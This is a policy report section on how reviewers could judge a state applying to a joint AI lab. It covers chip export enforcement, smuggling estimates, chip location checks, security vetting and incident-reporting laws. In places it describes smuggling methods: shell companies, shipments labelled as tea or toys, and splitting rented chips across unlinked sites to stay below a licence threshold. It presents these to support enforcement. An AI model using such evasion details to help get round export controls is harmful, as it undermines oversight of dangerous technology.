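Customs officers need to have and use the power to open and seize cargo, including cargo in transit. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese chip sellers have told journalists they use foreign shell companies and label shipments as tea or toys. With the government's permission, reviewers could send twenty crates of dummy servers through the candidate's ports under similar labels and count how many the officers stop.

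End-use checks are visits to buyers to see whether exported goods are at the licensed location and used for the licensed purpose. Reviewers can pick buyers at random and join the visits. One visit soon after delivery isn't enough, because the buyer can move the chips afterwards. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions a broker's $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among those that smugglers allegedly diverted to China.

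Penalties have to be large compared with the profits. If a smuggler has a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine must be about ten times the profit to make smuggling unprofitable on average. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year. In the United States, an exporter is guilty of a crime only if the violation was wilful. BIS can fine companies without proving that they knew about the violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so, which gives companies a reason not to look too closely at their customers. Reviewers should therefore ask which fines the candidate has collected, and from whom, as well as what the law permits.

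| Claim | What reviewers could do | Likely grade | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law on chips, re-export and remote use | Read it and put difficult cases to officials | Observed | No quiet exemptions |
| A competent licensing office | Submit invented applications | Tested | Equal care with well-connected companies |
| Effective customs inspections | Send disguised dummy servers through ports | Tested | Equal care on other routes |
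| Regular end-use checks | Choose the buyers and join the visits | Observed | No removal of chips afterwards |
| Real penalties | Read judgments and trace payments | Observed | Willingness to punish a state-owned firm |
| Little smuggling overall | Compare with other states' trade data and cases | Corroborated in part | No smuggling that everyone missed |

### Little smuggling or little enforcement

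Suppose the candidate has prosecuted two chip smugglers in five years. This could mean that it has hardly any smuggling, or that it hardly looks for it:

prosecutions = smuggling operations × share detected × share of those prosecuted

A state with five smuggling operations would bring two prosecutions if it detected half of them and prosecuted 80% of those detected. A state with a hundred operations would also bring two if it detected 4% and prosecuted half of those. Reviewers therefore need figures besides the number of prosecutions to judge how much smuggling occurs and how much of it the state detects.

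The most useful figures are the number of end-use checks per licence and the share that fail. Suppose two candidates have each issued 1,000 licences and each found two buyers who couldn't produce their chips. The first made 200 checks, so 1% failed, while the second made only 10, so 20% failed. If each candidate chose its checks at random, the true failure rate is probably between 0.1% and 3.6% for the first and between 2.5% and 56% for the second (95% confidence intervals). The second candidate may have a serious problem or just bad luck, but it has made too few checks to know. Officials often visit the buyers they suspect, which raises the failure rate, so reviewers should ask for new checks on randomly chosen licences.

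These checks cover only buyers who applied for a licence. To find chips that never went through the licensing office, reviewers can compare the candidate's trade statistics with those of its partners. If other countries record $900 million of AI servers going to the candidate but its own customs service records $600 million arriving, the difference needs an explanation. It may be innocent, such as goods in transit or a customs category that mixes AI servers with ordinary computers. A sudden change is harder to explain innocently. Grunewald and Fist cite customs data, analysed by Nikkei Asia, showing that shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions.

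Cases that other states discovered are also informative, because they give a rough measure of what the candidate misses. Suppose other states have uncovered 20 smuggling operations that ran through the candidate, and its own officers had already found 5 of them. The candidate then seems to detect about a quarter of operations. If it has found 12 in all, the total is probably around

12 ÷ (5 ÷ 20) = 48

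Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. In practice, both tend to find the same large, clumsy operations, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate. Many candidates will also have too few cases for a meaningful estimate, and their partners may not want to disclose open investigations.

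### How many chips get through

The published estimates all concern chips smuggled into China, and they are very uncertain. Grunewald and Fist drew on news reports about sellers and their orders, and multiplied a plausible number of sellers by a plausible volume for each to get a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they consider these data patchy and probably unreliable.

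Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first method started with chips that indictments and journalists alleged had left the legal supply chain, which added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method started with sellers inside China, much as Grunewald and Fist did, and gave 700,000. Combining the two produced a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

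Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made a third estimate. The table compares all three by number of chips.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled the Chinese market on the same work. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI put it between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 detected chips reached China, a detection rate of 10% would mean 1.5 million in total, while 80% would mean fewer than 190,000. A review could improve on this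 estimate for a single candidate, since it would have that country's own records of checks and cases.

The largest case so far concerns the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors charged several employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips through an intermediary identified in the indictment as Company-1. They allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used the quantities it was buying, and that brokers sent most of the servers on to China. They trace $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025. A customs service could have noticed that a company was importing far more servers than it had room for. But according to Epoch AI, BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public. A transit state may do nothing for months because nobody has told it about an investigation, so reviewers should ask when the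 candidate learned of a case and what it did next.

Grunewald and Fist report that Singaporean authorities arrested three people on suspicion of diverting AI servers worth $390 million. This is good evidence that Singapore can act against large smugglers when it learns of them. The arrests would be better evidence of routine enforcement if Singapore's own inspectors found the case than if a foreign government or an informant reported it. Reviewers would need the case file to find out how the case was discovered.

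A second case involving Singapore shows how hard it can be to tell whether any chips are missing. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might have gone to China, or they might have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, and Epoch AI's model allows that none were smuggled. Singapore and Malaysia would have to pool their records to find out, because the importer was in one country and the machines were in the other.

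A buyer's line of business can also reveal smuggling. Bloomberg found that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A licensing office that asked why a drug maker needed so many chips might have stopped the shipments early.

### Chips that stay put and users who don't

A user barred from obtaining a chip can rent remote access to one instead of smuggling it, and for years American law mostly allowed this. BIS decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A candidate that has copied older American rules may therefore have a good law on chip shipments but no law on remote use.

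The United States narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

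12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take a little over a year to do 10^25 operations. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after receiving the chips. Operators that already had such a customer must get a licence within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027. Those that do not will face future export restrictions.

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that are linked to work as a unit. A Chinese company could apparently stay below it while renting 7,000 H100s, with 700 at each of ten unlinked sites. It would have trouble training one large model on them, but it could run many smaller jobs. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows about the customers, and a shell company can hide who they are. Reviewers could test the candidate's cloud companies by having a new firm with an unexplained source of money try to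 rent 1,000 chips. An operator that checks its customers properly should refuse, or at least find out who owns the firm.

The rule also added a licence requirement for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Projects with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports them. BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. The US government evidently did not treat the signature as proof of good enforcement. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries and BIS's capacity to enforce the new requirements.

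Congress had been working on the same problem, and the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post on a data-centre contractor's blog. The November rule attaches its condition to the chips themselves rather than controlling cloud services directly. That makes sense for a country whose companies design most of the chips, but a candidate that only hosts them would do better to regulate its cloud companies directly.

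### Checking where a chip is

Grunewald and Fist propose that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. BIS could then require this proof at regular intervals as a condition of an export licence. The idea relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its built-in key, as in hardware attestation, and sends it back. The time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

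maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old reply, and the signature prevents a different machine near the server from answering in the chip's place.

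Timing a chip's signed reply to a server is much better for ruling out a distant country than for confirming an address, because the reply time gives only a maximum distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and each millisecond the chip spends on its signature adds 150 km to that maximum. These delays can only make a chip seem further away than it is. If a candidate state borders a forbidden destination, even a one-millisecond reply leaves a circle 150 km in radius, which could cover both sides of the border. Using several servers in different places would narrow the area.

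Some chips won't reply to a location check. They may be broken, switched off, in storage or in a smuggler's container, and inspectors would have to visit to find out which. A thief who extracts a chip's secret key could make another machine impersonate it. The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues keeps the most sensitive machines off every outside network, so reviewers would have to install and guard a trusted server on site to check those chips. Location checks also don't reveal who is using a chip over the internet. But they could reduce a register of 20,000 chips to the few hundred that inspectors need to see in person.

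Nvidia announced optional monitoring software in December 2025 that can report where a customer's chips are, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. The CAIS Action Fund, an American campaign group, supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location verification compulsory for exported chips. For now, a candidate could ask its data centres to use such software, and reviewers could compare the results with a physical count of the chips.

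The State Department's planned cargo system in Panama, the "Silicon Highway", would check shipments in transit by combining cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records. Qualifying cargo would go through faster. Bureaucracy Times reports that the department planned to spend up to $50 million on the pilot and a possible expansion to other countries. Applications closed on 20 August 2026, and by mid-November there was no confirmed award or start date. A cryptographic signature on a customs form would show who submitted it and that nobody had changed it since, but a smuggler could still sign a form that describes servers as toys, so customs officers would still have to open some crates.

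### Approval before access

The United States' Data Center Validated End-User programme, which began in October 2024, examines foreign data centres before allowing approved operators to receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. It is the closest existing parallel to a pre-admission review, although it approves companies rather than states.

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires an applicant to disclose its ownership, its ties to governments and armed forces, the chips it wants and why, and its current and potential customers unless the law forbids disclosing them. The applicant must also describe its physical security, network, staff access, suppliers and plan for handling incidents, and estimate how much computing each use will need. BIS encourages applicants to send in a draft first and offers comments on it, according to its *Validated End User Program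 FAQs*. A joint AI lab could also offer comments on drafts, so that candidates can fix gaps before the formal review.

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides on the application. It considers the host country's export controls and whether the host government has given assurances that the technology will be used safely and securely (Federal Register, 2024). The applicant must agree to on-site reviews by American officials, but the committee decides case by case whether one is needed before approval. The government might therefore take most of the application on trust at first. After approval, the operator reports twice a year on which chips it holds, when they arrived, who received them, how it is using them, and who its customers are. The government can suspend or withdraw the approval.

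The AI Diffusion Rule added much stricter guidelines in 2025. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* calls for a count of chips at each site, including those lost, broken or resold, an annual security audit by an accredited outside company, and a shipment security plan, with thefts reported within 30 days. It also requires special protection for any connection fast enough to copy out an advanced model's weights in six months or less. For a one-terabyte model, this means any connection faster than about 500,000 bits per second. The November 2026 rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, so these guidelines may be more useful to a joint AI lab as a template than as a description of current American practice.

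Few operators seem to have used the programme. BIS expected only ten applications when it issued the 2024 rule. Approved data centres appear in the regulations by name and location, so outsiders can check who has passed. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no publicly reported approvals as of October 2025 for four of the largest American AI projects in the Gulf.

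The Gulf projects relied on separate agreements, and the public knows little about most of them. The most detailed is between Microsoft and G42, an AI company aligned with the government of the United Arab Emirates. Neither company has released the text, but according to Chavez, G42 agreed to screen its customers and exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to review compliance, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. The agreement appears to cover only systems that Microsoft operates. Although the agreement did not require it, G42 also removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Reviewers could confirm the removal by walking through the data centre.

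A much larger preliminary deal would reportedly allow the Emirates up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require auditable logs, and give the United States the right to inspect. Expectations were similar for Saudi Arabia, where the state-owned company HUMAIN would start with 18,000 chips, but neither government had announced a security agreement for that project by October 2025. If either country applied to join a joint AI lab, the other members would need to see the full agreements and the results of any American inspections. Otherwise, they would be relying on Washington's judgement of a deal in which American companies have a large commercial interest.

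## Vetting of people with access

A joint AI lab must give some people access to its weights and methods, and any of them could betray it, even with technical limits on what one insider can copy. The members would therefore want to know how a candidate state decides whom to trust.

### How a security clearance works

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see secrets up to a certain level. The process varies by country but usually begins when an employer confirms that a job requires access. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire. The American form, the SF-86, asks about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign travel and contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record.

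Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records and ask other agencies what they know. For higher clearance levels, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. An official then decides whether to grant the clearance. American officials follow guidelines called SEAD-4, whose factors include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Officials also weigh the circumstances, so a debt that the applicant disclosed and is repaying counts against them less than one they hid.

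People with a clearance must report changes such as a new foreign partner. The government repeats the investigation every few years or searches its databases continuously for arrests and debts. If it finds a problem, it can suspend the clearance at once and withdraw it after a fuller inquiry. Withdrawal protects the lab only if someone also closes the person's accounts and cancels their door pass. Reviewers can check this by comparing the dates of the last ten withdrawals with the computer logs.

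### What reviewers can check

Reviewers can read the vetting law, compare the list of people with access against the register of clearances, and count the staff. The staffing figures allow a revealing calculation:

hours per case = investigators × hours each works per month ÷ cases completed per month

If 12 investigators each work 150 hours a month and together complete 900 cases a month, they spend an average of two hours on each case. That is enough to search a few databases but not to interview former colleagues, even if the official procedure requires interviews. If another 5,400 cases are pending, a new applicant will wait about six months.

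Slow vetting is a security problem because managers who need people to start work may give them temporary access. The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues allows provisional access during vetting only with compensating controls. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that American clearance procedures were too slow to bring outside AI specialists into government during a crisis. Software can shorten the wait, but Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*, reports experts' warning that an AI system could misinterpret research partnerships and miss real espionage unless humans make the final judgement.

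Anonymised case files show whether investigators did what the rules require. If investigators skipped a check in one case in twenty, a random sample of 59 files would probably reveal it. The refusal rate is harder to interpret. A service that refuses 1% of applicants may be careless, or employers may already have turned away the doubtful ones.

With the government's permission, reviewers could also put a few volunteers through vetting with invented problems in their backgrounds, such as an undeclared business abroad, and see whether investigators find the problems.

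| Claim | What reviewers could do | Likely grade | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with access has a clearance | Compare the access list with the register | Observed | No unlisted access |
| Enough trained staff | Count staff and pending cases | Observed | The same effort after admission |
| Thorough investigations | Read case files, send in test applicants | Tested | Complete police and foreign records |
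| Consistent decisions | Give several officials the same invented file | Tested | No political pressure in real cases |
| Prompt withdrawal of access | Compare withdrawals with computer logs | Observed | Managers who report problems |
| Loyal staff | Ask members' intelligence agencies for warnings | Taken on trust | Nearly the whole claim |
| No spies in the vetting service | Ask members' intelligence agencies for warnings | Taken on trust | Nearly the whole claim |

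Investigators can find only what somebody recorded and is willing to share. If someone being vetted spent ten years in a country that doesn't answer enquiries, the investigation can't cover those years. Members could fill some gaps by searching their own records on people who had lived on their territory.

Even a complete vetting file shows only that officials knew of no good reason to distrust the person on the day they approved access. It can't establish loyalty, and the person may fall into debt or meet an intelligence recruiter a year later.

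A spy inside the vetting service would be even worse, because they could approve other spies and give a foreign power a list of everyone with access, along with each person's debts and affairs. Even if this happened, the files that the reviewers read could all be in order.

### Government clearance or private tiers

Private companies run many of the data centres that might hold the lab's weights, so the candidate has to decide who will vet those companies' staff. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the government can help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers, or the organisation can vet them itself under a scheme of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5.

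Access levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for the people in charge of the weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form but checked only against sources that a company can lawfully use. At the top two levels, the organisation also interviews applicants and their references. From SenL-3, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4, they must also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 they must also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The organisation repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

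Only people with SenL-5 may enter the hardened Red Zone without an escort. At least two authorised people must always be present, so a bribed employee would need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but they leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. It probably can't be enough on its own, because an attacker as strong as the standard assumes could invent a convincing past for an agent or recruit someone already in the job. A company can't search intelligence files for signs of either.

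AI companies are trying to build some of this capacity themselves. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier labs as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision.

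A candidate state has powers that companies lack, so its clearances should be better than company vetting at keeping out foreign agents. But clearances don't protect against the candidate's own intelligence service, which would know every cleared employee's weaknesses. If the members worry about that, they could require one of the two people in the room to be a citizen of another member state.

### Why screening catches few spies

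Spies are rare, so most people flagged by even a fairly accurate test will be innocent. The standard illustration comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American review of the polygraph, a device that records heart rate and other bodily signs while a person answers questions. Its example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a test more accurate than a real polygraph is likely to be. The results depend on how suspicious the examiners are.

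| Setting | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

On the suspicious setting, the chance that a flagged person is a spy is

8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.5%

The lenient setting raises this share to about 5%, but it lets eight of the ten spies through. The same test works much better on criminal suspects. Among 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty, the suspicious setting would flag 4,000 guilty people and about 800 innocent ones, so 83% of those flagged would be guilty. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but the base rate, meaning the share of the group that is guilty, is much higher among the suspects.

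The National Research Council stresses that the same conclusions hold for any method of similar accuracy. These conclusions would therefore apply to a background interview or to software that scores researchers by their foreign ties.

If a candidate reports that all 300 of its cleared staff passed a polygraph, that should not reassure the members much. The suspicious setting would have flagged about 48 of them even if all were loyal. Since all 300 passed, the examiners were probably using something closer to the lenient setting, which misses most spies.

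A flag is a reason to investigate further, but a poor reason to dismiss anyone. Suppose everyone who failed the first test took a second, equally accurate and independent one. About 256 innocent people and six spies would fail both. After a third test, about 41 innocent people and five spies would remain. Repeated checks can shrink the pool to a size that investigators can manage, but here they would miss half the spies. In practice, the checks would not be independent, and the National Research Council found no serious studies of combined screening.

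Real polygraphs are probably less accurate than the example assumes. All 57 studies that the review used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, so the examiner could ask about a particular act, such as taking a file. Screening relies on broader questions, such as whether someone has ever betrayed a secret. A trained spy may also learn to control the bodily signs that a polygraph measures. According to the review, polygraph programmes can deter some people and lead others to confess, but they can also make an agency careless about its other defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the department's polygraph programme to ending its use for screening.

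### Herman Simm

A review might reveal little about the person in charge of security, as the case of Herman Simm shows. Simm, who was later sentenced to twelve years as an informant, headed the security department of Estonia's defence ministry for five years, until November 2006, according to The Baltic Times' *Informant sentenced to twelve years*. He therefore held the post when Estonia joined NATO in 2004. His duties included signing agreements with partner countries on the protection of classified information.

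In February 2009, an Estonian court convicted Simm of treason and sentenced him to 12 and a half years in prison. He had passed on Estonian and NATO secrets from 1995 until his arrest in 2008, and investigators said that nearly 3,000 documents had gone to Russia, according to HeraldNet's *Estonian official convicted of treason in spy case* (2009). *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* (Schmid and Ulrich, Der Spiegel, 2010) reports that a classified NATO analysis ranked him among the most damaging spies in the alliance's history.

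If reviewers like those a joint AI lab would send had visited the ministry in 2003, they would have found a department for protecting secrets, an official in charge of it and agreements with partner countries. Simm would probably have shown them round. His colleagues would have had little bad to say about him, judging by the state honour he received at the presidential palace in February 2006 for his service to the nation. Everything the reviewers saw could have been genuine without revealing that Simm had been working for Russia for eight years.

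Reviewers might have noticed Simm's past, since Schmid and Ulrich describe him as a former KGB colonel. But Estonia had been part of the Soviet Union until 1991, and many of its experienced officials must have begun their careers in Soviet institutions. A rule excluding all of them would have removed many loyal people along with Simm.

More frequent screening might not have helped either, because a lie that gets past the first check of the records is likely to get past later ones. At the SL5 Standard's fastest pace, a person who spied for 13 years would be rescreened 12 times. If each rescreening had an independent 20% chance of catching them, the chance of catching them at least once would be 93%. Since the rescreenings are probably not independent, the true chance could be much closer to 20%.

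Counterintelligence, the work of finding foreign spies, does not depend on a suspect's own answers. The Estonian Security Police present the case of Estonia's former security chief, who spied for Russia, as proof that their counterintelligence officers are good. Reviewers could ask whether the candidate has ever caught a spy in a senior post and what it did next. *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009) lists lost credibility and prestige as part of the damage. A government that accepts such damage and puts its own former security chief on trial has given the members some reason to believe it would tell them about the next spy.

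Reviewers could also ask who vets the head of vetting. It is safest if a separate agency that doesn't report to the same minister does this. Reviewers should also check how much secret material the head can see, since approving clearances doesn't require reading the secrets they protect.

### Foreign researchers

Some governments would like to exclude certain nationalities altogether because judging individuals is difficult. The United States argued about this for much of 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

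Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for one of the models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but Just Security points out that it could impose similar controls on future models from any lab.

Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee argued for exclusion in a letter that month about American national laboratories, which Chinese nationals had visited more than 5,000 times in the 2025 fiscal year. According to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026), they cited China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and introduced a bill to limit access. The law makes a person's record a less reliable basis for judging them, because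 a researcher who is honest when hired may still give in if officials threaten their parents. American investigators also cannot easily check what someone did in Beijing.

Just Security argues for deciding access by a person's contacts and conduct. It notes that American arms export rules already do this in some cases by screening employees for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents, or business ties there. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on official watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or run tests on dangerous capabilities would get a deeper review, and the few who could move the weights would get the deepest.

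Excluding foreigners would also badly weaken American labs. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. The Federation of American Scientists adds that researchers the government turns away keep their ideas and gain a reason to take them elsewhere, perhaps to an adversary.

Suppose agents are 1 in 100 among nationals of a hostile state, ten times as common as in the council's polygraph example. A ban would exclude 99 loyal people for every agent. The suspicious test would flag about 20 loyal people for every agent it caught, but would miss one agent in five. A ban may be justified for thirty people who can copy the weights, because the members can easily find thirty suitable citizens of their own. It is much harder to justify for a thousand researchers, most of whom never touch the weights.

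An arrest in October 2026 intensified the debate. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). They also allege that the engineer frequently exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted the engineer to join a Saudi AI project. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the charges are true.

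A ban on Chinese researchers would not have affected this engineer, and a rule based on American export law probably wouldn't have either, because that law generally treats permanent residents like citizens. The engineer had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). A review of foreign contacts might have raised questions, but it would also have raised them about many innocent people with families abroad. Screening had not worked, but OpenAI staff found the recorder through ordinary vigilance in the building about two days after it was installed.

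Nearly everyone in a joint AI lab is a foreigner to most of the member states. The members would have to agree on one rule for dual citizens and citizens of non-member states, and reviewers would check whether the candidate state could apply it. An American member might also need export licences before it could share controlled technology with the candidate's researchers.

### Recognising another state's clearances

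The members could vet every researcher centrally or accept one another's clearances. Mutual recognition is quicker, and a person's home state usually has the best records on them. There is some precedent in the American arms export rules that Just Security describes, under which a clearance from the government of the country where the foreign company is based is accepted for certain transfers.

Recognition also means that each member depends on the weakest vetting service among them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of 12 members has a 5% chance of having a spy in its vetting service. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one service has a spy is

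1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

If members fully recognized each other's vetting decisions, a spy in one member's service could approve people for every member's sites instead of only that member's own.

Clearances with the same name may involve different checks. One country may search police records for a "secret" clearance while another also interviews former employers. Reviewers can compare the two procedures check by check and list what the candidate would have to add. Thiergart and colleagues leave open what would count as equivalent screening for people who aren't American citizens, so the members can't take a definition from that work. A reasonable compromise is for the home state to investigate and for the lab to make its own decision about anyone who would work directly with the weights. The lab would also need to know about earlier refusals, because someone whom one member rejected could otherwise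 apply through another.

Privacy law limits how much of a vetting file the candidate state can share. The file contains medical and financial details, as well as information about relatives who never agreed to an investigation. Privacy law can also hinder the vetting itself. In California, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must explain the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. A witness told the US Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be shown to the person it concerns.

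Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. States could similarly send one another a clearance's level and expiry date but not the reasons behind it. The receiving state would then have to trust that the investigation was done well. When only thirty people have access, removing names from their files may not keep them anonymous during the review, because a job title and a university would identify most of them. Reviewers could instead read older files from another ministry, provided the same service had handled them.

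Vetting can also discriminate against people who have done nothing wrong. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react to a polygraph as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already suspect them. Reviewers could look for bias by giving officials pairs of invented files that differ only in the applicant's birthplace and counting how often the decisions differ.

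The members might ask the candidate to deny access to people of a particular nationality, and the candidate's courts might strike down such a rule. The candidate's lawyers should settle whether the rule is lawful before admission, because a researcher who wins a case against it a year later could be entitled to access that the other members thought they had ruled out.

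## Reporting of security and AI incidents

Even a candidate with careful vetting and strong defences will have failures. The other members would need to hear about them quickly to change passwords, cut network links or stop sending new weights. The candidate would therefore promise to report security incidents, such as a theft of weights, and AI incidents, in which an AI system causes harm or exceeds the limits its developer set. Reviewers would begin with its record of past reports.

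### Why a clean record is weak evidence

A clean record is ambiguous for the same reason as a short list of smuggling prosecutions:

reports = incidents × share detected × share reported

Suppose a careful state has 20 incidents in a year, detects 75% of them and reports 80% of those it detects. It files 12 reports. A careless state has 100 incidents, detects 10% and reports half of those, so it files 5. A reviewer who took fewer reports to mean better security would prefer the careless state, even though it had five times as many incidents.

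An empty record can also come about by luck. If a state has 40 incidents a year, detects 5% and reports half of those, each incident has a 2.5% chance of ending up in a report. The chance of a year with no reports at all is

(1 − 0.025)^40 ≈ 36%

The kinds of incident recorded may be more informative than the number. A security team that logs dozens of lost passes and blocked intrusions is evidently looking for incidents, and would probably notice a more serious one. Members could also ask for records of near misses. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, defines these as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

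### Reporting duties in law

Three American states and the EU have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. A candidate could use any of these laws as a template.

California's SB 53, the first of the three laws compared here, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same 72-hour limit. All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

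The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance). The code of practice gives the deadlines for these reports.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
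| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act with code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

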